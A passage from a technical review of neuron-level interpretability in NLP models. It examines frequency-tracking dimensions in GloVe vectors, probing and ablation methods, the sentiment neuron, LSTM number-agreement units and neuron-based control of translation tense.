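If all 50 entries were the same size, any two would account for 4% of the squared length. In the vector for "king", entries 26 and 31 are the two largest. Their signs are also reversed between the two words, which would fit dimension 31 rising with word frequency and dimension 26 falling. Two words can't establish a trend, but they suggest that Jiwei Li's group numbered the dimensions from one. If the group had started from zero, as many programs do, its dimension 31 would be the next entry along, which is only −0.042 for "king".

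The size of these entries affects the erasure test. A hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the weight is 0.5, zeroing an entry of 2 changes the sum by 1, while zeroing an entry of 0.2 changes it by 0.1. Large inputs also tend to produce large weight updates during training, because the update to a weight is proportional to its input. A network could therefore learn to rely on dimension 31 partly because its values are large, regardless of what they track.

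Zero lies between dimension 31's values for "king" and "unk", so zeroing the dimension probably makes the network process a common word as a rarer one. Some of the damage may therefore be the spoofing described earlier. The researchers did not try replacing the dimension with its average value instead.

### Training again without them

The researchers report how well each set of networks did on test data. The first seven rows give accuracy, so higher is better. The last row gives the mean squared error in predicting log frequency, so lower is better.

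| Task | GloVe, all dimensions | GloVe without 31 | GloVe without 31 and 26 | GloVe with dropout | word2vec, all dimensions | word2vec with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| Names | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Phrases | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.893 |
| Prefix | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.339 | 0.317 | 0.301 | 0.289 |
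| Suffix | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.209 | 0.239 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| Sentiment | 0.857 | 0.818 | 0.860 | 0.820 | 0.826 | 0.819 |
| Shape | 0.256 | 0.259 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.224 |
| Frequency (error) | 0.349 | 0.355 | 0.413 | 0.861 | 1.059 | 1.486 |

Networks retrained without dimensions 31 and 26 do slightly better on six of the seven labelling tasks and slightly worse on the seventh, word shape. These differences are small enough to come from ordinary variation between training runs, which the paper does not report. The one larger drop is in sentiment when only dimension 31 is removed, and it is about 17 of the 446 test words. It disappears when both dimensions are removed, so it is probably chance too.

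Frequency is only slightly harder to predict without the two dimensions. If the logarithms are natural, the typical error is a factor of about 1.8 with all the dimensions, 1.9 without those two, and 2.8 with word2vec.

A trained network can therefore depend heavily on a dimension that its task does not need. Zeroing dimension 31 harms a network that has learned to use it, even though a network trained without that dimension performs just as well as one trained with it.

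These results don't show that the tasks don't need frequency information. The other 48 dimensions still predict frequency much better than all 50 of word2vec's, so the retrained networks had almost as much information about it as before. They might get it from the length of the vector, which is about 4.5 for "king" and 3.2 for "unk" with entries 31 and 26 left out. Grammar is another clue, because a network that can recognize a preposition can guess that the word is common.

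Jiwei Li's group conclude that the networks used dimensions 31 and 26 because word frequency is useful, and got frequency information from other dimensions once these two were removed. The scores are equally consistent with the tasks making little use of frequency. The word2vec results somewhat support this second explanation for parts of speech, names and phrases, where word2vec is almost as accurate as GloVe even though its error in predicting frequency is three times as large. Word2vec does worse on the other four labelling tasks, but dimensions 31 and 26 can't be the reason, since GloVe keeps its lead without them.

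A researcher could separate the two interpretations by regressing every dimension on log frequency, subtracting the predicted part, and retraining the networks. This would remove the linear relationship with log frequency from every dimension, not just the two that track it most obviously.

Sajjad and colleagues overstate the finding in their 2021 survey when they write that the two frequency neurons "play an important role in all predictions". Dimension 26 became dominant only in networks trained without dimension 31, and without either dimension, no labelling task lost more than 0.006 in accuracy. The experiment supports the narrower claim that networks trained on these vectors without dropout tend to rely on a frequency dimension when they have one, but can learn these tasks about as well when they don't.

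### Dropout changed the networks, not the table

The survey also misstates where dropout was applied in the same experiment. The researchers used pretrained GloVe vectors throughout and applied dropout to the networks that learned the tasks. The survey instead describes a GloVe model trained without dropout, which had specialized frequency neurons, and one trained with dropout, where the information was more redundant. The contrast shows what the task networks used, not how GloVe stores frequency.

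Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero at each training step, here with a probability of 0.2. Because dimension 31 is zeroed in about one example in five, training encourages the network to use other dimensions as well. Importance became more evenly spread across dimensions, as Jiwei Li's group expected.

Some of that change may come from the test itself. A network trained with dropout on its inputs has often received a zero in dimension 31, so a zero there is a less unusual input. The dropout networks were also mostly less accurate, which suggests that their original losses were higher. If so, the same absolute increase in loss would give a lower importance score.

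Dropout spread importance more evenly, but it lowered accuracy in 13 of the 14 comparisons in the table. The exception was predicting suffixes from GloVe. Part-of-speech accuracy with GloVe fell from 0.912 to 0.857. Removing the two dimensions and retraining also spread importance out, with almost no loss of accuracy on the labelling tasks.

### How frequency gets into the vectors

GloVe learns from a table of counts. Let $X_{ij}$ be the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$, and $X_i$ the total of these counts for word $i$. In the 2014 design by Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, each word has a vector $w_i$ for its role as the central word and a vector $\tilde w_i$ for its role as a neighbour, or context. It also has a bias for each role, a single number, written $b_i$ and $\tilde b_i$. Training adjusts them all to minimize

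$$J = \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\big(w_i \cdot \tilde w_j + b_i + \tilde b_j - \log X_{ij}\big)^2$$

The dot product of the two vectors plus the two biases should come close to the logarithm of the count. The function $f$ sets how much each pair matters:

$$f(x) = \min\big(1,\; (x/100)^{3/4}\big)$$

A pair of words that never occur together has a weight of 0, a pair seen 10 times has 0.18, and a pair seen 100 times or more has 1.

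The counts depend on how common each word is. If $P_{ij} = X_{ij}/X_i$ is the share of word $i$'s contexts taken up by word $j$, then

$$\log X_{ij} = \log P_{ij} + \log X_i$$

If a word becomes twice as common but appears with the same context words in the same proportions, every entry in its row of the log co-occurrence matrix rises by 0.69. Pennington and colleagues note that $\log X_i$ is the same for every context, so the bias $b_i$ can absorb it. In principle, the biases could hold each word's frequency and leave the vectors free of it, but the published table contains only the vectors.

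However, a vector can do a bias's job too. Suppose that in some dimension $d$ all the context vectors have nearly the same value, κ. The part of the fit that belongs to word $i$ is then

$$w_i \cdot \tilde w_j + b_i \;\approx\; (b_i + \kappa\, w_{id}) + \sum_{k \neq d} w_{ik}\,\tilde w_{jk}$$

The term $\kappa\, w_{id}$ adds the same amount to the whole row, just as $b_i$ does, so only their sum affects the fit. For example, if κ is 2 and the sum for a word's row should be 6, a bias of 6 with an entry of 0 fits as well as a bias of 0 with an entry of 3.

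A formula from Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, leads to the same conclusion. They show that, with the context vectors and biases held fixed, the best vector for a word is the solution of a weighted linear regression:

$$w_i^* = (V^{\top} D V)^{-1} V^{\top} D\,(\log x_i - b_i - c)$$

Here the rows of $V$ are the context vectors of the words that occur near word $i$, $D$ holds the weights from $f$, $x_i$ is the word's row of counts, and $c$ holds the context biases. A dimension with the same value $κ$ in every row of $V$ works like the constant term in a regression. Lowering the word's bias $b_i$ by 1 raises its vector's entry in that dimension by $1/κ$ and changes nothing else.

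Since the fit allows any split, the split depends on how training proceeds. GloVe uses AdaGrad, which shrinks each number's updates according to the size of its past gradients. The gradient for $w_{id}$ is always κ times the gradient for $b_i$, and AdaGrad's scaling cancels the κ. If both numbers start at zero and κ is positive, they move together and end up equal. In the example, both would reach 2, so the vector would supply 4 of the 6 and the bias 2. Real training starts from random values and changes all the vectors at once, so the split won't be this neat, but nothing in the procedure pushes frequency out of the vectors and into the biases.

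The same reasoning might explain why two dimensions track frequency. The count $X_{ij}$ also rises with how common the context word is. If the central-word vectors were nearly constant in some other dimension, the context vectors could encode the context word's frequency in that dimension. According to Vallebueno and colleagues, the original GloVe program adds each word's two vectors together at the end. Both dimensions would then track frequency in the published vectors. One could rise with frequency while the other falls, because κ can be negative.

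Nobody seems to have checked whether dimensions 31 and 26 arose this way. Each published vector is the sum of a word vector and a context vector, so it can't show whether the context vectors alone were nearly constant in any dimension. Checking would require retraining GloVe and saving the word vectors, context vectors and biases separately.

It is also odd that frequency sits mostly in individual dimensions. The objective depends on the vectors only through their dot products, which don't change if every vector is rotated in the same way. Just as a rotation can turn (5, 0) into (3, 4), one could spread frequency over all 50 dimensions without affecting the fit. AdaGrad may be part of the reason this didn't happen, because it scales the updates for each dimension separately, which makes training depend on the choice of axes.

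The number 31 is arbitrary, since a new training run from different random values could put frequency in another dimension. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on Wikipedia twice to examine the effect of different starting values. They were looking for categories of meaning, such as jobs and cars, and noticed that dimensions can have quite different averages. In their first table, dimension 221 averages 0.37 over the whole vocabulary and dimension 57 averages −0.05. Names of jobs average 0.38 in dimension 221, which is so close to the average for all words that it doesn't suggest the dimension encodes jobs. Their average of 0.44 in dimension 57 might, because it is well above that dimension's overall average.

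The measure compares the words of a category with the rest of the vocabulary, so a frequency dimension could distort its results. A category made up mostly of common words would stand out on that dimension even if the dimension had nothing to do with the category's meaning.

### Why word2vec has no such dimension

Jiwei Li's group found no word2vec dimension strongly associated with frequency. They suggest this is due to subsampling, in which word2vec skips many occurrences of common words during training.

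Subsampling should weaken the effect of frequency, but it is unlikely to remove it. In the usual rule, the share of a word's occurrences that is kept is inversely proportional to the square root of its frequency. If one common word is 10,000 times as frequent as another, it is still 100 times as frequent after subsampling, which halves the difference on a logarithmic scale. Counts from the subsampled text would still depend considerably on word frequency, and GloVe's biases or vectors would still have to fit that dependence.

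GloVe's weighting function also limits the influence of common words, but frequency dimensions appeared anyway. The weight changes how much each error counts, but the model still fits $\log X_{ij}$, which depends on word frequency.

The training objective offers another explanation. The skip-gram version of word2vec predicts which words occur near a given word. Pennington and colleagues write its probability for context $j$ as

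$$Q_{ij} = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot \tilde w_j)}{\sum_k \exp(w_i \cdot \tilde w_k)}$$

Adding the same amount to all of word $i$'s scores multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same probabilities as 11, 12 and 13. A nearly constant context dimension is therefore no use for recording how common word $i$ is, but in GloVe it can help fit the counts.

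The model needs information about how common the context words are, because common words are likely to appear near almost any word. The context vectors can hold this information, and the standard word2vec program saves only the central-word vectors. GloVe's published vectors are the sum of the central-word and context vectors. In practice, word2vec replaces the formula with an approximation that takes less computation, so frequency may not cancel exactly.

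Training word2vec and GloVe with and without subsampling would show which explanation matters more. If subsampling is the main reason, word2vec should develop a frequency dimension when trained on the full text, and GloVe's frequency dimensions should shrink when its text is subsampled. If the objective is the main reason, only GloVe should have frequency dimensions, with or without subsampling. Jiwei Li's group did not run this comparison.

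### Frequency as a direction

Frequency can also lie along a direction that combines many dimensions, and erasing single dimensions could miss it. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) looked for such directions in several published sets of word vectors, including 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors.

Mu and Viswanath found that the vectors in each set share a large common part. In GloVe, the average of all the vectors has a length of 3.15, compared with 8.30 for a typical single vector. In word2vec, the figures are 0.69 and 2.04. If every context vector contains the same vector μ, then the product $w_i \cdot \mu$ is the same for every context, so it can act as an extra bias even if no dimension is constant. This is only indirect support for the argument about GloVe, because they measured the published sums and not the context vectors alone.

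After subtracting the average vector, they used principal component analysis to find the directions with the most variance. A good deal about a word's frequency can be inferred from its position along the top two directions. They show this in a plot but don't give a correlation or name the set of vectors in the caption.

They then removed the average and the top few directions from every vector, two directions for GloVe and three for word2vec. This is an unusual thing to do, since data compression normally keeps the directions with the most variance and discards the rest. They tested the result by comparing the similarity of word vectors with people's ratings of how similar the words are. The scores are rank correlations multiplied by 100:

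| Test set | GloVe before | GloVe after | word2vec before | word2vec after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RG65 | 76.96 | 74.36 | 76.08 | 78.34 |
| WordSim-353 | 73.79 | 76.79 | 68.29 | 69.05 |
| Rare words | 46.41 | 52.04 | 53.74 | 54.33 |
| MEN | 80.49 | 81.78 | 78.20 | 79.08 |
| MTurk | 69.29 | 70.85 | 68.23 | 69.35 |
| SimLex-999 | 40.83 | 44.97 | 44.20 | 45.10 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 28.33 | 32.23 | 36.35 | 36.50 |

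GloVe's score on RG65 fell, although Mu and Viswanath describe the improvement as consistent across all seven sets. On average, GloVe gained 2.4 points and word2vec gained 1.0. GloVe's largest gain was on rare words.

Frequency can distort these comparisons. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Suppose, for example, that the first of three dimensions tracks frequency and the other two track meaning. Two common but unrelated words, (4, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 1), have a cosine of 0.94, which makes them look like near-synonyms. A common word and a rare one with the same meaning, (4, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), have a cosine of −0.51. Without the frequency dimension, the cosine is 0 for the unrelated words and 1 for the words with the same meaning.

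Mu and Viswanath also trained networks to classify texts, using 40 combinations of vectors, dataset and network design. The processed vectors did better than the originals in 34 of these and about as well in the rest. This result and the retraining experiment by Jiwei Li's group both suggest that a network can learn such tasks without the vectors' most prominent directions. But the processing removes all the information in those directions, so the result doesn't show that word frequency was the harmful part.

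Word2vec could in principle contain as much frequency information as GloVe, but spread across more dimensions. Suppose frequency contributes a variance of 0.1 to each of 50 dimensions, and independent noise contributes 1. Frequency then explains only 9% of the variance of any single dimension. If frequency raises all the dimensions together, it explains 83% of the variance of their sum, because the noise partly cancels. Checking one dimension at a time would miss almost all of this frequency information.

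But the networks in the frequency task could combine all 50 dimensions, and their error was still three times as large with word2vec. So, at least in those two tables, the difference does not come only from how widely the information is spread.

### Later versions of GloVe

Frequency also affects how precisely GloVe can estimate a word's vector. Vallebueno and colleagues used the regression formula to estimate the uncertainty of 300-dimensional vectors trained on American texts from 1900 to 1999, and found that it falls steadily as words become more common. In their model, doubling the number of contexts of the same kind halves the variance of a word's estimated vector. Rare words therefore have noisier values in every dimension, which may account for some of the variation in dimensions 31 and 26 that frequency does not explain.

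In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained a replacement for the 2014 table on a 2024 copy of Wikipedia and two copies of Gigaword, 11.9 billion words and punctuation marks in all. They kept the same objective, weighting function and AdaGrad optimizer. The new 50-dimensional vectors perform much like the old ones at recognizing names in a standard 2003 test, with an F1 of 89.74 compared with 89.52, and better on news from 2023, with 84.64 compared with 82.10. The paper does not examine individual dimensions or measure how the vectors relate to word frequency.

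So the evidence for two frequency dimensions still comes from the 2014 table. The Stanford NLP Group offers the new 50-dimensional vectors for download, so correlating each dimension with log frequency would be an easy first check. If the training objective causes the vectors to encode frequency, the correlation should appear again, probably in different dimensions. The new vocabulary has about 1.29 million entries, including words that occur only 20 times, and the noise in those words' vectors could hide a relationship that is clear among common words. A fair comparison would use the words that both tables contain, with counts from each table's own training text.

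## How do neurons found for a particular grammatical or semantic property compare?

A researcher can find the neurons for verb tense or parts of speech by starting from labelled words instead of comparing separately trained models. Dalvi and colleagues did this alongside their cross-model ranking, using a method they call linguistic correlation analysis. They used the same probe to identify their position neuron and to get the neuron counts for each word class.

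### A probe with two penalties

The probe is a logistic regression. It gives each label $l$ a vector of weights $\theta_l$, one weight per neuron, and turns the neuron values $z_i$ of word $i$ into a probability for each label:

$$P_\theta(l \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid x_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

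The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the third adds up their squares. Using both penalties together is called an elastic net.

The two penalties treat similar neurons differently. Suppose neuron B always has 0.9 times the value of neuron A, and their combined effect on the probe must equal that of a weight of 2 on A. The absolute penalty is lowest with all the weight on A, since using B alone would take a weight of 2.22. The squared penalty is lowest with weights of about 1.10 on A and 0.99 on B, because squaring penalizes one large weight more than two moderate ones. With only the absolute penalty, B would drop out of the ranking although it holds the same information as A. Dalvi's group wanted to balance the two penalties because they expected some properties to depend on single neurons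 and others on groups.

A grid search on English part-of-speech tagging led to a strength of $10^{-5}$ for both the absolute and squared penalties, which lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points compared with no penalty. At higher strengths, the absolute penalty reduces accuracy more than the squared penalty does. At $10^{-3}$, accuracy falls from 94.0% to 82.8% with the absolute penalty and is 93.7% with the squared penalty.

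To rank the neurons for a whole set of labels, the researchers select the neurons with the largest absolute weights for each label, as they do for the neuron counts, but start with a much smaller share of the total weight. Neurons selected for any label go to the top of the ranking. They then raise the share step by step, adding newly selected neurons below those already ranked. Suppose the absolute weights of neurons A, B and C are 5, 3 and 2 for nouns, and 1, 1 and 8 for verbs. At a share of 50%, the method selects A for nouns and C for verbs, so both rank above B.

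Every label has the same share at each step, however rare it is, so a neuron that helps to recognize only an uncommon tag can rank as high as one that helps to recognize nouns.

### What a tenth of the neurons can predict

The table compares the earlier English part-of-speech results with those for other tasks and for language models. It shows the probe's accuracy with all the neurons, and with only the top or bottom tenth, either with the rest zeroed or after retraining. It also includes a baseline that uses no neurons and gives each word its most frequent tag, or the most frequent tag overall if the word is unknown.

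| Model and task | Baseline | All neurons | Zeroed, top / bottom | Retrained, top / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English parts of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 69.8 / 15.8 | 89.1 / 80.6 |
| Translation, English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 51.5 / 16.3 | 85.6 / 73.4 |
| Translation, German parts of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 65.9 / 15.7 | 91.4 / 77.1 |
| Language model, English parts of speech | 91.6 | 92.9 | 54.2 / 18.4 | 85.8 / 62.4 |
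| Language model, German parts of speech | 89.3 | 92.3 | 39.7 / 16.7 | 87.2 / 41.7 |

The retrained figures show redundancy, but comparing them with the baseline, which gives each word its usual tag, makes it less clear what information is redundant. For English parts of speech, even the retrained top tenth does worse than the baseline. A probe could reach the bottom tenth's 80.6% by recognizing common words, even if no neuron represents nouns or verbs as such. The semantic tags are somewhat better evidence that the neurons encode more than word identity, because all the neurons together beat the baseline by 5.9 points and the top tenth beats it by 1.4. In French, the probe falls below the baseline on parts of speech in the language model and on finer grammatical tags in the translation model.

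The gap between the retrained top and bottom tenths averages 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues speculate that translation models spread information more widely. The difference could also come from reading direction, which they mention, or from model size. If the language model has two layers of 500 neurons and reads in one direction, a tenth of it is 100 neurons, half as many as in the translation model. German also raises the language models' average gap, which would be 18.8 points without it.

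Neurons near the top of these rankings are often easy to interpret. Neuron 1902 is strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "Supports" and strongly negative on past forms such as "misappropriated". Some neurons respond to all forms of adjectives, while others respond specifically to comparatives or superlatives.

### Does translation depend on the part-of-speech neurons?

In the removal experiment mentioned at the start, removing neurons by the part-of-speech ranking did less damage than removing them from the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing them from the bottom. Dalvi's group also removed neurons by the semantic-tag ranking, which did slightly more damage than using the part-of-speech ranking but still less than starting from the top of the cross-model ranking. They used an English–French model and show the BLEU losses only in a chart.

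The researchers expected removing the probe's top-ranked neurons to harm translation less than removing the cross-model ranking's, because a part-of-speech probe finds neurons for only one kind of information and translation needs many. Giving rare tags an equal share may also weaken the effect of the part-of-speech ranking, because neurons for those tags would affect few words in a test set.

The comparison does not include a random order. Removing neurons in a random order would probably also do more damage than starting from the bottom of the cross-model ranking and less than starting from the top. So the result shows that the probe's rankings are worse than the cross-model ranking at finding the neurons that matter for translation, but it does not show that they are better than chance.

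### Testing a ranking with the probe that produced it

Dalvi's group used the same kind of classifier, or probe, to rank the neurons and to test the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, since a strong probe may score well even on badly chosen neurons.

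To separate the two, they combined different rankings with different probes. They worked mainly with M-BERT, a multilingual Transformer with 768 neurons per layer, on properties such as tense, number and gender in nine languages. One probe was linear, close to Dalvi's. The other, from earlier work, assumes that each neuron's values follow a bell curve. They tested each probe on the rankings from both probes, a third ranking of their own, the reverse of each ranking, and a random order.

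In nearly half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, every ranking did better than random and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected. In the rest, one probe did better with random or reversed neurons than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the bell-curve probe's ranking than with its own.

Part of the bell-curve probe's success came from memorizing words, which the linear probe did less. The researchers measured memorization by assigning random labels to words and training each probe to predict them. A probe that learns such labels well can also do well on a real property by memorizing which words have it.

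Antverg and Belinkov's second objection is that a probe can't show whether the model uses the information. To test whether it does, they changed the top neurons in each ranking and looked at which word the model then predicted. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted the same word with the property changed, such as "made" instead of "makes".

Setting neurons to zero was not informative, because in most cases about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be zeroed without affecting the output. Moving neurons towards their average values for the other label worked better. With 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, this produced the intended change in 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same neurons produced it in none.

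Their own ranking, Probeless, generally worked best in this test. It needs no classifier. For a property with two labels, such as past and present, a neuron's score is the difference between its average values for the two:

$$r_j = |q_j(\text{past}) - q_j(\text{present})|$$

With more than two labels, the score is the sum of the differences over all pairs. It depends on the scale of a neuron's values. A neuron that averages 0.5 on past verbs and 0.3 on present ones scores 0.2, even if its values overlap so much that it hardly distinguishes them. A neuron that is always 0.01 on past verbs and −0.01 on present ones separates them perfectly but scores only 0.02.

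The test favours Probeless. It shifts each neuron's value by a multiple of the difference between its label averages, with larger multiples for higher-ranked neurons. Probeless ranks the neurons with the largest differences first, so it produces the largest total change for any given number of neurons. Some of its advantage may come from these larger changes, but they can't explain everything, since the linear ranking did slightly better on English tense in all three layers, using about twice as many neurons.

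*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) later compared Probeless with Dalvi's elastic-net method by how well the neurons each selected agreed with the choices of other methods. Probeless scored higher in most cases. With four other methods as the reference, for example, it scored 0.368 and the elastic net 0.342, even though two of those four used the elastic net's penalties separately, which one might expect to favour the elastic net. Agreement between methods is still weaker evidence than an experiment on the model.

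The first objection applies to the accuracy figures for Dalvi's top and bottom tenths of neurons, but not to the translation experiment, which used the probe only to rank the neurons and measured performance with BLEU.

### The sentiment neuron

Researchers used a probe to find one of the best-known single neurons. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a logistic regression on its final memory values to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using only the absolute-value penalty. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to one that was highly predictive of sentiment on its own.

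A threshold on this neuron classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 neurons. Radford's group concluded that the neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

That doesn't follow, because the other 4,095 units might do almost as well without it. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this on four collections of reviews. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

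| Units available to the classifier | Film-review sentences (Stanford) | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | Full IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and accuracy on the Stanford sentences rose slightly. Some other neurons performed almost as well individually. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and most outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron is still unusual, since it takes about 100 others to match it, but the model clearly stores sentiment elsewhere too.

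The absolute-value penalty may have made the neuron look more exclusive than it was. The penalty favours the single strongest neuron and drops others with overlapping information, as in the example of A and B.

However, Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's inputs. The language model still computed it at every byte, and it could influence the other neurons through the network's recurrent connections, so some of the sentiment information in those neurons may have come from it. Their test shows that a classifier doesn't need the neuron, but not what the language model would lose without it.

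Radford's group fixed the neuron at 1 or −1 while the model generated text, and the reviews became mostly positive or mostly negative. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, which the researchers thought might reflect the training data, where five-star reviews outnumber one-star reviews by more than five to one. They give sample reviews but no success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliably the neuron controls sentiment.

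### Two neurons for singular and plural

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched for neurons important to subject-verb agreement by removing neurons from the model itself. After "the boy near the cars", an English language model should give "greets" a higher probability than "greet", even though the nearest noun is plural.

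They used an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units, and set each unit to zero in turn. Only two units had an exceptional effect, unit 776 when the subject was plural and unit 988 when it was singular. The table shows how often the model preferred the correct verb, with a dash where removing the unit lowered this figure by less than 10 points.

| Start of the sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
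|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Sentences from real texts | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Guessing would give 50%, so removing one of 1,300 units reduces the model from good performance to chance in the hardest cases. In short sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit does little harm. Ten other units in the second layer track the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when the subject is close to the verb. Removing those ten together reduced performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did.

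The two long-range units work much like the bracket entry described earlier. Unit 988 stores a negative value when a singular subject appears, holds it across the words in between by keeping its forget gate open, and releases it in time for the verb. In the idealized version of this mechanism, the unit holds zero after a plural subject, so setting it to zero may signal "no singular subject" to the model as well as remove information. Either way, the model uses the unit to choose the verb.

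Another unit, 1150, helps to set the gates. Its activation rises while the main verb is still to come and drops sharply afterwards. Its connections to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, which helps the two units keep their values. Its connections to their input gates are strongly negative, which keeps out the grammatical number of later nouns.

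Lakretz and colleagues found unit 1150 with a probe for syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at a word. Depth tends to increase with position, and a position neuron could easily have been mistaken for a syntax neuron, so they chose test words that covered the combinations of depth and position evenly. Including word frequency as an extra variable made almost no difference. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) built on these units to study sentences with one dependency inside another.

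The main findings held in models trained from other starting weights, so a cross-model ranking might well find these neurons too. Removing neurons and measuring perplexity might miss them, because few of the words a language model predicts involve difficult agreement.

### Neurons that favour one label

When a network classifies words directly, its output weights can replace the probe. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, trained an LSTM with 50 neurons to mark names of people, places, organizations and other entities in news text. The labels also distinguish words that begin a name from words that continue one.

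They multiplied each neuron's value $h_i$ by the weight $W_{ij}$ that connects it to label $j$, and compared the average result on words that received the label with the average on all other words:

$$s_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[W_{ij}h_i \mid \text{label } j\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[W_{ij}h_i \mid \text{another label}\big]$$

If the weight is 2 and the neuron averages 0.6 on the first words of people's names and −0.1 elsewhere, the sensitivity is 1.4. Unlike Probeless, this measure doesn't rank a neuron highly just because its values are large, since a small output weight offsets them.

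Some neurons were sensitive mainly to one or two labels. Neuron 10 had a sensitivity of 1.05 to the first word of a miscellaneous name and at most 0.18 to any other label. Neuron 17 was most sensitive to the first word of a place name (1.17) and the later words of a miscellaneous name (1.29). Neuron 7 had a sensitivity of at most 0.10 to any label.

Xin and colleagues then zeroed neurons in order of their sensitivity to one label. Accuracy on that label fell much faster than accuracy on the others, while overall accuracy stayed almost the same. Most words in news text aren't part of a name, so a model can mislabel most names of one kind with little effect on its overall accuracy. A ranking based on overall accuracy could therefore put neurons that matter mainly for one label near the bottom.

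This measure also misses indirect effects. Lakretz's unit 1150 acts through other units, so its output weights don't clearly favor singular or plural verbs. A measure like Xin's would probably rate it as unimportant for agreement.

### Changing the tense of a translation

Bau and colleagues tried to control individual properties of a translation, such as tense, by changing neurons in the encoder of an English–Spanish model. They tested how well each neuron's value on an English word predicted the property in the matching Spanish word. They then changed the most predictive neurons, using their average values for the two tenses as a guide in the case of tense, and checked the new translation with automatic tagging and word alignment.

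| Change | Neurons changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The figures for number and gender are the best the researchers achieved, and changing more neurons didn't improve them. Controlling tense lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points at its best success rate.

The tense neuron affected more translations than its success rates suggest. Of 1,225 past-tense cases, only 85 stayed purely in the past. In 311, the word no longer matched any past or present verb in the translation. Bau's group count these as partial successes because the original tense was gone, but some could be damaged translations.

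They suggest that number and gender are harder to control because the model spreads them over more neurons. For gender, part of the reason may be that most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model often has to find a different word. In one example, the translation of "Questions" changes from the feminine "Cuestiones" to the masculine "Temas". A low success rate could therefore reflect a lack of suitable synonyms. Testing only nouns with both forms, such as "trabajadores" and "trabajadoras" for male and female workers, would help separate the two explanations.

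The group also changed the tense of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" in all five target languages. In Spanish, setting the tense neuron to zero was enough to turn the past into the present. French required a value of −20 and Chinese −50, although an LSTM's hidden values always lie between −1 and 1. The French and Chinese results therefore show that the decoder responds to the neuron at values that never occur in normal translation.

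In the English–Arabic model, setting the tense neuron to 10, again far outside its normal range, changed the verb to the present. MinCorr would rank this same neuron near the bottom.

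## How much of the ranking comes from the measure and not the model?

The English–Arabic tense neuron shows that a cross-model ranking can miss neurons that matter. Such a ranking may also place some neurons too high. Position and punctuation neurons could rank high partly because correlation favours simple signals and because translation scores give common words the most weight. The repetitive language of UN documents may also raise their rank, as may the use of the same test sentences for all the compared models.

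### What correlation rewards

Suppose neurons $x$ and $y$, in two separately trained models, both carry a signal $s$, such as word position, mixed with noise. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of their variance that come from the signal. If every quantity has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then

$$x = \sqrt{r_1}\,s + \sqrt{1-r_1}\,e_1 \qquad\quad y = \sqrt{r_2}\,s + \sqrt{1-r_2}\,e_2$$

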